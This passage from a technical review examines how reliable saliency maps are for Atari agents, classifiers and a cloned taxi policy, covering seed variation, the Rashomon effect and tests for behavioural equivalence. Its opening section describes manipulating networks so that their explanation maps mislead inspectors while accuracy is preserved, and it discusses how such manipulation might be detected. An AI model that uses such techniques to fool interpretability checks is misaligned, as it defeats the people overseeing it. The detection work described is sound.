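Checking accuracy or reward is unlikely to reveal the manipulation, because the attacker trains the network to preserve both. Heo and colleagues also added random noise to the weights, in case the altered maps depended on precise weight values. As they increased the noise, the accuracy of the original and manipulated ResNet50 networks fell similarly, and the false maps largely remained.

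A second explanation method helps expose manipulation only in some cases. When Heo and colleagues manipulated VGG19 through Grad-CAM, gradient maps never met the threshold for the false target, so comparing the two methods might have raised suspicion. When they manipulated ResNet50 through relevance propagation, gradient maps met the threshold on 81% of photographs, so an inspector comparing those two methods would often have found that they agreed on a wrong explanation.

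Corrupting pixels worked better. Heo and colleagues corrupted the input pixels of a DenseNet121 with altered Grad-CAM maps in different orders and measured how much its predictions worsened. The order given by the original network's map worsened both networks' predictions about equally, which suggests that the manipulated network still relied on much the same parts of the image. The order given by the manipulated network's own map did less damage than a random order. An inspector could run this last comparison without access to the original network.

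Failing such a test indicates that a map is wrong, but not that anyone tampered with it. In Huber and colleagues' Atari benchmark, maps from ordinary methods sometimes scored no better than random maps, even though nobody had manipulated the agents. Huai and colleagues did not run a pixel-removal test on their retrained agents, so it isn't clear whether those agents still relied on the original pixels. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, finds that researchers in this area have given interpretability comparatively little attention.

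Some manipulations cannot be detected from a model's outputs on realistic inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) relies on the fact that realistic inputs occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. A function defined on that surface can be extended to the rest of the space with any slope at right angles to the surface. A manipulator can therefore choose that part of the gradient freely without changing the output on any realistic input.

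Atari screens offer a simple example because some pixels may never light up. Suppose a border pixel $x_b$ is 0 in every frame the game can produce. Adding $100x_b$ to a Q-value leaves all outputs during play unchanged, so ordinary play would not reveal the change, but the pixel now has a gradient of 100 and could dominate the map. An inspector could find the change by brightening the pixel by hand, which creates a frame the game never would. A blur-based occlusion map would not highlight the pixel if its surroundings were also black.

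## Differences between policies trained from different seeds

Retraining an agent from a different seed changes its weights, so its saliency map for a stored frame will usually change too, even if nobody has tampered with the frame, the network or the explanation method. The apparent size of the change depends partly on how much the agents' strategies differ, and partly on whether one compares single pixels or whole objects.

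### How a seed affects the map

Gradient and occlusion maps depend only on the function a network computes, so changing the seed changes these maps only if it changes that function. For example, if one network is a copy of another with its hidden units in a different order, their weight tables look unrelated, but they compute the same function and have identical maps.

Starting weights can directly make saliency maps differ between seeds because training may never change some of them. In plain gradient training, the update to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so in a linear agent the weight for a pixel that is always 0 never changes. If one seed sets that weight to 0.02 and another to −0.05, the two gradient maps will still show magnitudes of 0.02 and 0.05 at that pixel after a million updates. The effect is less simple in a convolutional network because it applies the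 same filters across the whole screen.

Exploration has a larger effect, because each agent collects its own training data. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, note that bad starting weights or unlucky early actions can leave an agent stuck in a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves, so that it never earns a high reward. Agents trained from different seeds may also learn different strategies that both score well, such as tunnelling early in Breakout or clearing the bricks row by row.

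Some differences arise only because agents learn at different speeds. Beylier and colleagues built their own versions of Pong and tracked the saliency of ten agents per version through training. Saliency was highest first on the displayed scores, then on the ball, then on the opponent's paddle, and only late in training on the agent's own paddle, around the time performance improved. If one seed learns more slowly than another, their maps after the same number of steps could differ because the runs are at different stages. Comparing agents with the same score would reduce this problem, if the scores are reliable.

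### How much scores vary

Clary and colleagues measured how reliable agents' game scores are. They trained agents with three actor-critic algorithms (A2C, ACKTR and PPO2) on Beam Rider, Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using ten seeds for each pairing of algorithm and game. They then recorded each trained agent's final scores over 100 games.

In some cases, all ten seeds had similar score distributions, and the variation was within each agent. Someone who played only a few games per agent could easily have mistaken this variation for a difference between seeds. On Breakout, the PPO2 agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, with a mean of 209.3 and a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error comes from all 1,000 games, the scores of single games have a standard deviation of about 101, so an average over ten games would typically be off by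 about 32 points.

In Q\*bert, the scores of individual A2C agents fell into two clusters, and the mean of 2,425 was among the least common scores. Scores in Space Invaders also formed two clusters, but only when Clary and colleagues pooled them across agents, which suggests that some seeds learned to play better than others. The maps of a strong and a weak Space Invaders agent might therefore reflect different strategies. In Q\*bert, a good game and a bad game by the same agent may contain different frames. Clary and colleagues recorded only scores, so it isn't known whether the agents' maps would form similar clusters.

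### The hierarchical attention profile

Beylier and colleagues compared seeds through their hierarchical attention profiles, or h-profiles, which give one number per labelled object. (The word "attention" here means saliency, since these networks have no attention layers.)

The calculation uses layer-wise relevance propagation twice. The first pass distributes the network's output over the 512 units of the last hidden layer, and the method keeps the smallest set of units, $S$, that accounts for at least 90% of the total. The second pass starts from each kept unit separately, gives it a relevance of 1 and distributes that relevance over the pixels. For object $o_j$, made up of the pixels $P_{o_j}$, the profile is

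$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S} R_k^{(\text{output})}(x)\,R_j^{(k)}(x), \qquad R_j^{(k)}(x)=\sum_{p\in P_{o_j}} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of frames, $R_k^{(\text{output})}$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, and $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to unit $k$. Suppose two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. The first has 0.5 of its relevance on the ball and 0.2 on the bricks, and the second has 0.1 on the ball and 0.7 on the bricks. The ball then gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the bricks get 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. The method averages these numbers over 50 frames, and the published plots show the averages as proportions.

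The 50 frames came from games played by ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents. In Breakout, collecting new frames at each evaluation changed two of the algorithms' saliency on the ball and bricks at some points in training, but the final profiles were similar.

The profile also leaves out the background, where gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps had more than 60% of their saliency in the team's versions of Pong. With those methods, two seeds could have identical profiles even if most of the saliency in their maps was distributed differently. Relevance propagation had the largest share of saliency on objects, which is one reason Beylier and colleagues chose it.

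Some agreement between seeds comes from the image rather than from learning. Doubling the size of the Pong ball substantially increased the saliency on it, even in untrained agents. Agents from every seed receive images with objects of the same size, so their saliency profiles will be somewhat alike before training begins.

### Comparing seeds with algorithms

The main experiment covered Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. In each game, the team trained ten agents from different seeds with each of four algorithms: the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO, the deep Q-network (DQN), and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns instead of only the average. All agents had the same network design.

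Early in training, the algorithms produced similar saliency profiles. In Breakout, saliency moved away from the bricks and the score display and towards the ball and paddle before scores had noticeably improved. The profiles later diverged, and the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. DQN agents scored only about 200, but QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents all scored around 400, so skill alone doesn't explain the difference.

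To test whether profiles differed by algorithm, Beylier and colleagues used ANOSIM, short for analysis of similarities. This test takes the distance between every pair of profiles, ranks the distances from smallest to largest, and compares the average rank of pairs from different groups, $\bar r_B$, with that of pairs from the same group, $\bar r_W$:

$$R = \frac{\bar r_B - \bar r_W}{M/2}, \qquad M = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

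With $n = 40$ agents there are $M = 780$ pairs, of which 180 share an algorithm and 600 do not. $R$ is 1 if every pair that shares an algorithm is closer together than every pair that does not, and about 0 if grouping the agents by algorithm makes no difference.

Ignoring ties, $R = 2P - 1$, where $P$ is the probability that a randomly chosen between-algorithm distance is larger than a randomly chosen within-algorithm one.

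| Game | ANOSIM $R$ | Implied $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.80 | 90% |
| Space Invaders | 0.88 | 94% |
| Breakout | 0.90 | 95% |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.93 | 96.5% |

These values are higher than the $R$ of about 0.67 that would result if profiles differed only between Q-learning agents (DQN and QR-DQN) and actor-critics (A2C and PPO). At least some algorithms within the same group must therefore have had distinguishable profiles.

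A high $R$ does not mean that seeds agree closely, because the test uses only the order of the distances. Imagine two algorithms with three seeds each, and compare only the bricks' share of saliency:

| Case | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds nearly identical | 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 | 1 |
| Seeds far apart | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 1 |

In the second case, one seed has three times as much saliency on the bricks as another seed of the same algorithm, but $R$ is still 1 because the gap between the algorithms is larger. $R$ only compares distances within an algorithm to distances between algorithms. In Pong, for example, two agents trained with the same algorithm are further apart than two trained with different algorithms about one time in ten. Judging how closely seeds agree requires the within-algorithm distances themselves. Beylier and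 colleagues show these only in plots, alongside error bars and shaded bands for the standard deviation, and give no typical distance between two seeds in the text.

The p-values also give little information about the size of the effect. ANOSIM repeatedly shuffles the group labels and counts how often the shuffled labels give an $R$ at least as high as the real labels do. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01, and Beylier and colleagues report p = 0.01 for every game. Some of their figure captions give p < 0.01, which 99 shuffles can't produce.

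### Fifty seeds of Pong

The largest group of seeds comes from the team's own Pong games. In the baseline version, the agent gained a point for scoring with the ball and lost one for missing it. A second version added another ball that had no effect on the reward. In a third version, the agent also gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it.

Fifty A2C agents were trained on each version of the game. On average, agents that earned nothing from the second ball had more saliency on the first, and agents that earned rewards from both had more on the second. Comparing these two groups gave $R = 0.97$, which means that the distance between two agents from different groups was larger than the distance between two agents from the same group about 98.5% of the time. This test excluded the baseline agents because their game had no second ball.

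Beylier and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward, but by their description the balls also moved differently. The unrewarded second ball bounced off both paddles, while the rewarded one passed through the opponent's. The test therefore can't isolate the effect of the reward, though it does show that the 50 seeds in each group were similar enough for a change in the game to be detectable.

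The team also checked whether the saliency matched the agents' behaviour. They gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. On average, agents interacted more with the ball that had more saliency, and retraining agents with the balls' colours swapped did not change the pattern. Even agents that earned nothing from the second ball sometimes went for it, which fits the saliency that remained on it.

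### Other saliency methods

A difference that appears under several explanation methods is less likely to be an artifact of one method. Beylier and colleagues repeated the Atari comparison with gradient maps, SmoothGrad and blur-based occlusion, using five agents per algorithm on Breakout and Space Invaders. Saliency profiles still differed substantially between algorithms, and in Breakout all the methods placed a high share of the DQN and QR-DQN agents' saliency on the bricks.

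The absolute shares of saliency were less consistent. In A2C and PPO agents, SmoothGrad put more saliency on the bricks than the other methods. The researchers suggest that noise spread saliency from the ball and score display into the brick area. In their Pong games, the three extra methods also put more saliency on the agent's displayed score. A number such as "20% on the bricks" therefore depends on the method as well as the seed, while the ordering of the algorithms seems more robust.

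The replications also used a different target output, the activity of the last hidden layer rather than an action or a value. In A2C and PPO agents, the actor and the critic share this layer, so these maps mix what matters for the action with what matters for the value.

### Recolouring the bricks

If DQN agents really rely on the bricks more than A2C agents do, changing how the bricks look should hurt them more. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks in Breakout and measured the relative change in reward:

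$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

They ran all ten agents of each algorithm for ten episodes on each version, and repeated the test after every million training steps. $\Delta r$ approached −1, a near-total loss of reward, for DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed around 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any algorithm, although it changed a similar number of pixels.

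This is good evidence that the algorithms' profiles really differ. The scores collected by Clary and colleagues suggest that an average of ten Breakout games is noisy, but a near-total loss is far too large to be noise. The result also shows that an agent with a moderate share of its saliency on a feature is not necessarily vulnerable to changes in that feature. About 20% of the saliency in A2C and PPO agents was on the bricks, yet recolouring the bricks made almost no difference.

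The test is much weaker evidence about differences between seeds, because it compares averages over all ten agents of an algorithm. A more direct test would check whether the ten DQN agents differ in the same way, with those that have more saliency on the bricks losing more reward when the bricks change colour.

A further experiment shows that the data an agent learns from can change its map. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer of past transitions, but A2C and PPO do not. The team trained new agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 transitions. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Different seeds also fill the buffer with different transitions, so they could plausibly alter the map in the same way, but this experiment varied only the buffer's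 size.

Each buffer size had only three agents, which is few if runs vary widely. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when to join a conversation, using three seeds for each of two training objectives. They measured how much the model's decisions depended on its written reasoning, and did not measure saliency. This dependence varied more between runs than between objectives, and for one objective it ranged from −0.070 to +0.110 across seeds.

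### Agreement on single inputs and on groups

The Atari profiles reduce the 28,224 numbers in a stack of frames to four or five, so they can't show whether two seeds agree pixel by pixel. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compared seeds at both a fine and a coarse scale, but its agents plan delivery routes rather than play games.

Each problem has a depot and 50 customers, with constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. The policy builds a route by choosing one customer at a time. Afifi tested six kinds of policy, pairing each of three encoders, which process the problem, with each of two decoders, which choose the next customer. The hard-mask decoder can choose only customers that satisfy every constraint. The recourse decoder can break constraints during training, but doing so lowers its reward.

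For each kind of policy, Afifi trained one policy from each of four seeds and compared the gradient maps of all six pairs. The table shows how often both maps in a pair had the same top node (the most salient customer or depot) and the same most salient family of features, such as capacity and demand, geometry, or time windows.

| Encoder | Decoder | Top node | Dominant family |
|---|---|---|---|
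| Attention | Hard mask | 0.504 | 0.985 |
| Attention | Recourse | 0.512 | 0.948 |
| Graph | Hard mask | 0.517 | 0.808 |
| Graph | Recourse | 0.520 | 0.627 |
| Graph with mixture of experts | Hard mask | 0.509 | 0.894 |
| Graph with mixture of experts | Recourse | 0.504 | 0.631 |

Different seeds gave the same top node only about half the time, regardless of the policy. Agreement on the dominant family was always higher, ranging from about 0.63 to nearly 1. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also gave node agreement of around 0.5.

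Some of this difference comes from the number of options. Two seeds picking among 51 nodes at random would agree about 2% of the time, well below the observed 50%. Random agreement among four families would be 25% if they were equally likely, but they may not be. If the same family is dominant on 97% of each seed's decisions, two seeds will agree at least 94% of the time, even if they respond to completely different details of the problem. Afifi reports no chance level, so the score of 0.985 may mostly reflect one overall preference shared by all the seeds.

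The encoder itself may contribute to such a preference. When Afifi also removed the top node, the decision changed on 47% of steps in trained policies with the attention encoder and on 27% in copies with random weights. For the plain graph encoder, the figures were 49% and 12%. Part of the attention encoder's saliency therefore seems to come from its design, which every seed shares. This could help explain why its seeds agreed so well on the dominant family, although the check was on nodes, not families.

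Afifi attributes the low agreement on nodes to two things: many nodes have similar saliency, and the chosen customer is often only about two logits ahead of its best rival. Similar saliency could reorder the top nodes. The logit gap is a less convincing explanation, because under a softmax it makes the chosen customer about seven times as likely as the runner-up. Policies from two seeds may also choose different customers early in a route and then face different remaining choices, and Afifi doesn't say whether they were compared on the same partly built route. If they weren't, some of the disagreement comes from the states rather than the weights.

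Grouping pixels into objects can raise agreement between seeds for a purely statistical reason. Suppose the saliency of each pixel in an object varies independently between seeds, with a standard deviation of 50% of its mean. The standard deviation of the total over a 100-pixel object is then only 5% of its mean, because independent differences mostly cancel. For a four-pixel ball, it is still 25%. Averaging over many frames reduces the variation further, leaving any consistent tendency for a seed's saliency to be higher on one object than another, which is often what a researcher wants to know. Object shares also hide real differences within an object.

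For image classifiers, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, similarly argue for comparing saliency by region rather than by pixel. Their method, OSCAR, divides each saliency map into regions, ranks the regions by average saliency and takes each region's median rank across the test images. It then compares these rankings between networks.

Achara and colleagues trained one network to recognise blond hair on photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women, a second to recognise gender, and a third to recognise blond hair from more balanced data. They then correlated the first two networks' rankings of image regions after removing what each shared with the third. A high correlation suggests that the first network uses cues to gender to recognise blond hair. With Grad-CAM maps, the correlation was 0.96 for one network design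 and 0.85 for another, and it remained stable when all three networks were retrained from other seeds. Stability also depended on the explanation method, with relevance propagation giving steadier results for the VGG16 design and Grad-CAM for MobileNetV3.

The correlation between two networks' maps can stay the same across seeds even if the maps themselves change. The hair and gender networks might both rank the mouth highest with one seed and the chin highest with another, and the correlation could still be 0.96 each time. Achara and colleagues also started every network from weights already trained on a large collection of photographs, so their networks had much more in common across seeds than Atari agents that start from random weights.

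Fixed regions suit images in which everything stays in roughly the same place, such as cropped photographs of faces. In Breakout the ball moves, so a fixed region's rank would depend largely on how often the ball passed through it. Ranking labelled objects avoids this problem because the label moves with the ball.

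## Policies that act the same but have different maps

Two policies can choose the same action in every state they reach and still have different saliency maps. The simplest cause is redundancy in the observation. Suppose an agent chooses between "jump" and "wait", the logit of "wait" is always 1, and pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equally bright during play. Here are three possible policies:

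| Policy | Logit of "jump" | Gradient map | At (0.8, 0.8) | At (0.3, 0.3) | At (0.8, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $2x_1$ | 2, 0 | jump | wait | jump |
| Q | $2x_2$ | 0, 2 | jump | wait | wait |
| R | $x_1+x_2$ | 1, 1 | jump | wait | wait |

When the pixels match, the three policies have the same logits, probabilities and actions. They differ only in the last column, where the pixels no longer match. The maps correctly show that P depends on the first pixel and Q does not.

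The three policies act the same in ordinary play because the two pixels always change together. If both brighten by 0.01, the logit rises by 0.02 in all three policies. However, gradient maps and occlusion maps that dim one pixel measure the effect of changing one pixel while the other stays fixed, which never happens in the game. By contrast, policies that differ only by a shared shift in their logits act the same on every possible input.

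The training seed can determine which of these policies an agent learns. In a linear policy trained by plain gradient steps, two pixels that always have the same value get equal weight updates, so the difference between their weights stays at its starting value. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1 and training brings their sum to 2, they end at 1.2 and 0.8. If they start at −0.5 and 0.5, they end at 0.5 and 1.5. More data of the same kind wouldn't change the difference, but weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, would slowly reduce it.

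Atari observations contain a lot of redundancy. An object that hasn't moved appears in the same place in all four frames of a stack. If the opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball closely, its vertical position carries nearly the same information as the ball's.

### The Rashomon effect in classifiers

The existence of many models that fit the same data about equally well in different ways is called the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name into machine learning in 2001. It comes from an Akira Kurosawa film that shows a crime from four perspectives, as Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) recount in *Can we Agree?* The usual formal definition of a Rashomon set includes every model $f$ in a class $F$ whose loss $L$ is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model's loss $L^*$:

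$$R_\epsilon = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}$$

Networks with similar losses can make different decisions. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and counted the test inputs on which at least two similarly accurate networks disagreed. The share reached about 50% for small colour photographs. An image counts even if only one network disagrees with the rest, so a typical pair would disagree less often.

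Müller and colleagues accounted for this by comparing explanations only where two networks predicted the same label. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular data sets and 20 on news text, varying only the starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. These networks' outputs were nearly indistinguishable, with an average Jensen–Shannon distance between two networks' predictions of about 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

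The explanations varied far more. Top-k disagreement was high in nearly all cases, even though Müller and colleagues had first increased the number of samples until repeated explanations of the same network were stable. Gradient methods scored by Euclidean distance were the main exception, with small differences on the simpler tabular data. But they took gradients of probabilities, which nearly vanish when a network is confident, so some of those distances may be small only because the maps' values are small.

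To find which random choices matter most, Apicella and colleagues separately varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap between the networks' most salient features, and changing everything at once gave similar results. Starting weights also matter more than data order in the linear example, because reordering the data can't change the difference between two weights that always receive equal updates.

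The pattern was weaker for images, but Apicella and colleagues can't isolate the reason because they also used a different network design for them. They suggest that chance agreement is more likely for the colour photographs, where the top 10% contains about 307 numbers, but two random selections of 10% share 10% of their members on average, however many inputs there are.

Weight decay is another possible reason. The image networks had the same decay setting as the tabular ones but a learning rate 100 times higher. In a linear model trained for as long, with batches of 32 and a constant learning rate, about 98% of the initial difference between redundant weights would remain after training on the spoken-letter data, and almost none after training on the colour photographs. It is unknown whether this happens in the deep networks.

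More data can reduce disagreement if the new examples separate features that previously occurred together. Poiret and colleagues, who tested no neural networks, compared SHAP explanations from the three best conventional models on each of five data sets. Explanations based on fewer than 128 training examples varied greatly, and agreement generally improved with more examples. Part of the improvement may be an artifact of one of their measures, which compares each explanation with the average explanation at the largest sample size.

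Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, accept that good models disagree and look for statements that hold across all of them. They rank one feature above another only if every model agrees, and otherwise leave the pair unordered. A small collection of retrained networks could make this consensus look stronger than it is, because retraining finds only some of the good models. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng) instead proposes a sampling method that returns a small group of valid models chosen for their diverse attributions.

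### Establishing that two policies behave the same

Comparing behaviour is harder for agents, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next and the environment may be random. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) deals with this by comparing induced Markov chains. Let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. A deterministic policy $\pi$ fixes the action in every state, which leaves

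$$T^{\pi}(s,s') = T(s,\pi(s),s')$$

The induced chain consists of these probabilities for the starting state and every state that the policy can reach from it.

Behavioural equivalence means that two policies choose the same action in every state of a stated set, which here is the set of reachable states. Equivalent policies have identical chains. (The reverse is nearly true, except that two actions with exactly the same effect would also give identical chains.)

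COOL-MC builds the chain by looking up the policy's action in the starting state, adding every state that could follow, and repeating this for each new state. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability that the policy completes its task. Test games are less reliable. If two policies differ only in a state that comes up in one game in 1,000, 100 games have about a 90% chance of never reaching that state.

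### One hundred policies cloned from one expert

Gross and colleagues used a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The first job is always the same, and later passengers and destinations are random. The policy receives ten numbers, including the taxi's position, its fuel and the number of jobs done, and chooses among six actions.

Storm computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs. The team recorded this expert policy's action in every state and trained 100 networks from different seeds to copy it, a method called behavioural cloning. They then grouped the networks by their induced chains, which gave ten behavioural classes. The largest class contained 82 policies, all of which completed five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 policies each had a lower probability of doing so.

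For each of the 82 policies, Gross and colleagues combined gradient scores over all states in the expert data and ranked the ten features. Their definition of a Rashomon set is narrower for policies than the one used for classifiers, because all members must have identical chains and each must rank the features differently.

The list includes only policies that share a ranking with at least one other policy. It contains 21 policies with nine different rankings. If the list is complete, each of the other 61 policies has a unique ranking, so the 82 policies have 70 different rankings despite behaving identically.

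Requiring rankings to match exactly is a strict test, because swapping the two least important features is enough to make two policies count as different. Across the 21 listed policies, the same four features ("done", fuel and the taxi's two coordinates) always fill the top four places, and whether a passenger is on board always comes fifth.

Applying the rule of Laberge and colleagues to these rankings shows that all 21 policies agree on the order of 37 of the 45 possible pairs of features. The two least similar rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.85. These figures probably overstate the agreement among all 82 policies, since the list includes only policies that match another exactly. Gross and colleagues give no rankings for the 18 policies that failed, so it isn't clear whether policies that behave identically have more similar rankings than policies that don't.

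The top feature, "done", appears to mark the end of an episode, though Gross and colleagues don't define it. If so, it has the same value whenever the taxi still has a decision to make, so it can't explain why the taxi turns north in one state and east in another. A gradient can still be large for an input that never changes during play, as with the unlit border pixel in the earlier Atari example.

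The rankings also cover many more states than the test of behaviour does. The full environment has 72,064 states, but five of the equivalent policies together reach only 6,209. If both counts refer to the five-job task, none of the five policies reaches the other states, which make up at least 91% of those used for each ranking. The policies may choose different actions in those states, which could explain why their rankings differ. Recomputing the rankings on reachable states alone would remove this possibility. Any remaining differences could still come from redundant features or from logit shifts that never affect an action.

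### From five jobs to ten

To find out whether the internal differences matter in practice, Gross and colleagues took five policies from the Rashomon set and increased the number of jobs. The table gives the probability of completing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Policy 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
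| Policy 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Policy 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Policy 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the five | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Permissive policy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Optimal policy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The five policies are indistinguishable with five jobs, but with seven they range from certain failure to certain success. Only the task changed, so this is clear evidence that the policies were different functions from the start.

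Gross and colleagues say that majority voting beats picking one of the five policies at random, which is true at six and seven jobs but not at eight. At eight jobs, the vote never succeeds, while a random pick succeeds 4.6% of the time and policy 2 succeeds 23% of the time.

The permissive policy allows any action that at least one of the five would choose. Its perfect score is the best case the model checker found, so the allowed actions include a successful route, but something else would have to pick the right action each time.

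The evidence connecting the rankings to these failures is much weaker. Policies that are different functions may diverge after a shift, whether or not their feature rankings differ. There is no comparison of policies with the same ranking, such as policies 5, 15 and 50. If those three diverged as much as the five in the table, the rankings would be of little use for predicting robustness.

There is limited evidence that policies with similar maps may perform very differently. Assuming that Gross and colleagues number the policies consistently, the rankings for policies 4 and 5 are the same except that the two coordinates are swapped, but the policies' chances of completing seven jobs are 0.176 and 0.94. This is only one pair, and a ranking leaves out the size and sign of each score, so the full gradients might differ more.

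The team also did not trace the failures to a particular feature. The number of jobs done is an obvious candidate, because in the longer tasks the taxi keeps driving at counts where the five-job task would have ended. That feature ranks only between sixth and eighth in the listed policies, but the rank is an average over the old states, so the feature could still have a large effect in the new ones.

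### Underdetermined explanations or hidden differences

Gross and colleagues interpret their results in two ways. In their discussion, they argue that explanations are underdetermined, because the same behaviour has different, equally valid explanations and it is unclear which to trust. In their conclusion, they emphasise that the internal differences led to different behaviour after a shift, and they suggest that this offers an objective way to judge explanations. On this second view, the maps can reveal dispositions that have not yet affected the policies' behaviour.

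Which interpretation fits depends on what the map is supposed to explain. Someone studying the game might want to know which information a good player needs. We can't tell from policies P, Q and R whether that is $x_1$ or $x_2$, because either will do, so reading the map of just one trained network would give a false impression of certainty. It is reasonable to keep only what all the good policies share, as Laberge and colleagues do.

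Someone about to use policy P needs to know what P depends on, so the map of Q is irrelevant. P depends on $x_1$, regardless of what other networks might have done in its place. P's map shows this dependence, which no amount of ordinary play would reveal. The taxi experiment makes it plausible that such hidden differences are common even among policies that behave identically, but it doesn't establish that saliency rankings identify the differences that matter.

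Behavioural cloning also makes this an unusually controlled case, because all 100 networks learned from the same states and expert actions. Exact equivalence should be much rarer among agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so when their maps differ, their play will often differ too. Gross and colleagues suggest obtaining equivalent policies from ordinary training by pruning a trained network, which means removing parts of it, in a way that preserves its behaviour.

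Checking equivalence exactly would be impractical for most Atari agents, because the method requires a formal model of the game and a list of every state the policy can reach. Researchers can usually show only that two agents choose the same actions on a stored set of frames, and this check can miss more differences than the taxi test could.

When two policies act the same but rely on different inputs, how much the difference matters depends on what could make them act differently. If two agents rely on the same motionless wall but in different frames of a frame stack, they will act alike unless a frame gets corrupted. If one Pong agent relies on the ball and another on an opponent's paddle that follows the ball, a new opponent that moves differently could make the second agent miss.

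## Telling an unstable method from a real difference between policies

Saliency maps may highlight the ball more for one Breakout policy than for another because that policy relies on the ball more, or because the explanation method produced the difference. Repeating the method and trying a second one can rule out some faults in the method. Showing that the policies use the ball differently requires changing the ball and recording how each policy responds.

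### What counts as a real difference

An intervention is a stated change to the frame or the game, such as moving the ball five pixels to the left. Write $t(x)$ for frame $x$ after intervention $t$. The response of policy $i$ is the change in its action probabilities:

$$r_i(x,t) = \pi_i(t(x)) - \pi_i(x)$$

For a given set of frames and a given set of interventions on the ball, two policies really differ in their use of the ball if their responses to at least one intervention on at least one frame differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Suppose both policies give "left" a probability of 0.90, and removing the ball lowers it to 0.50 for one policy and 0.88 for the other. The responses are −0.40 and −0.02, so the first policy relies on the ball much more on this frame. Without a tolerance, almost any two networks would count as different, because their probabilities rarely match exactly.

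A claim that two policies are the same or different has to specify the states and perturbations used to compare them. Suppose two pixels always match during play, and policy P uses one while policy Q uses the other. The policies respond identically if both pixels dim together and differently if only one does. Someone interested only in ordinary play could leave out the single-pixel change and count P and Q as the same, while someone worried about a faulty camera would include it. The claim also has to specify which output was compared. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged, but a researcher comparing value estimates should record changes in Q-values instead.

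### A crossed design

In a crossed design, the researcher computes a map for every combination of policy, frame and method, and runs each combination at least twice. Five seeds, 50 shared frames, two methods and two runs make 1,000 maps. If one of the methods is RISE, its 500 maps take about 12 minutes at the 1.5 seconds per map that Huber and colleagues reported.

Let $y_{ijkr}$ be the ball's object share for policy $i$, frame $j$, method $k$ and run $r$. It splits into an overall average $\mu$ and several departures from it:

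$$y_{ijkr} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_k + (ab)_{ij} + (ac)_{ik} + (bc)_{jk} + (abc)_{ijk} + e_{ijkr}$$

If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the share:

$$\sigma^2_y = \sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_{ab} + \sigma^2_{ac} + \sigma^2_{bc} + \sigma^2_{abc} + \sigma^2_e$$

| Part | What a large variance means for the ball's share |
|---|---|
| Policy, $a$ | Some policies have a higher share across the frames and methods |
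| Frame, $b$ | Every policy has a higher share on some frames, for instance when the ball is near the paddle |
| Method, $c$ | One method puts more saliency on the ball whatever the policy |
| Policy and frame, $ab$ | The policies differ on some frames more than on others |
| Policy and method, $ac$ | The difference between the policies depends on the method |
| Frame and method, $bc$ | The methods differ on some frames more than on others |
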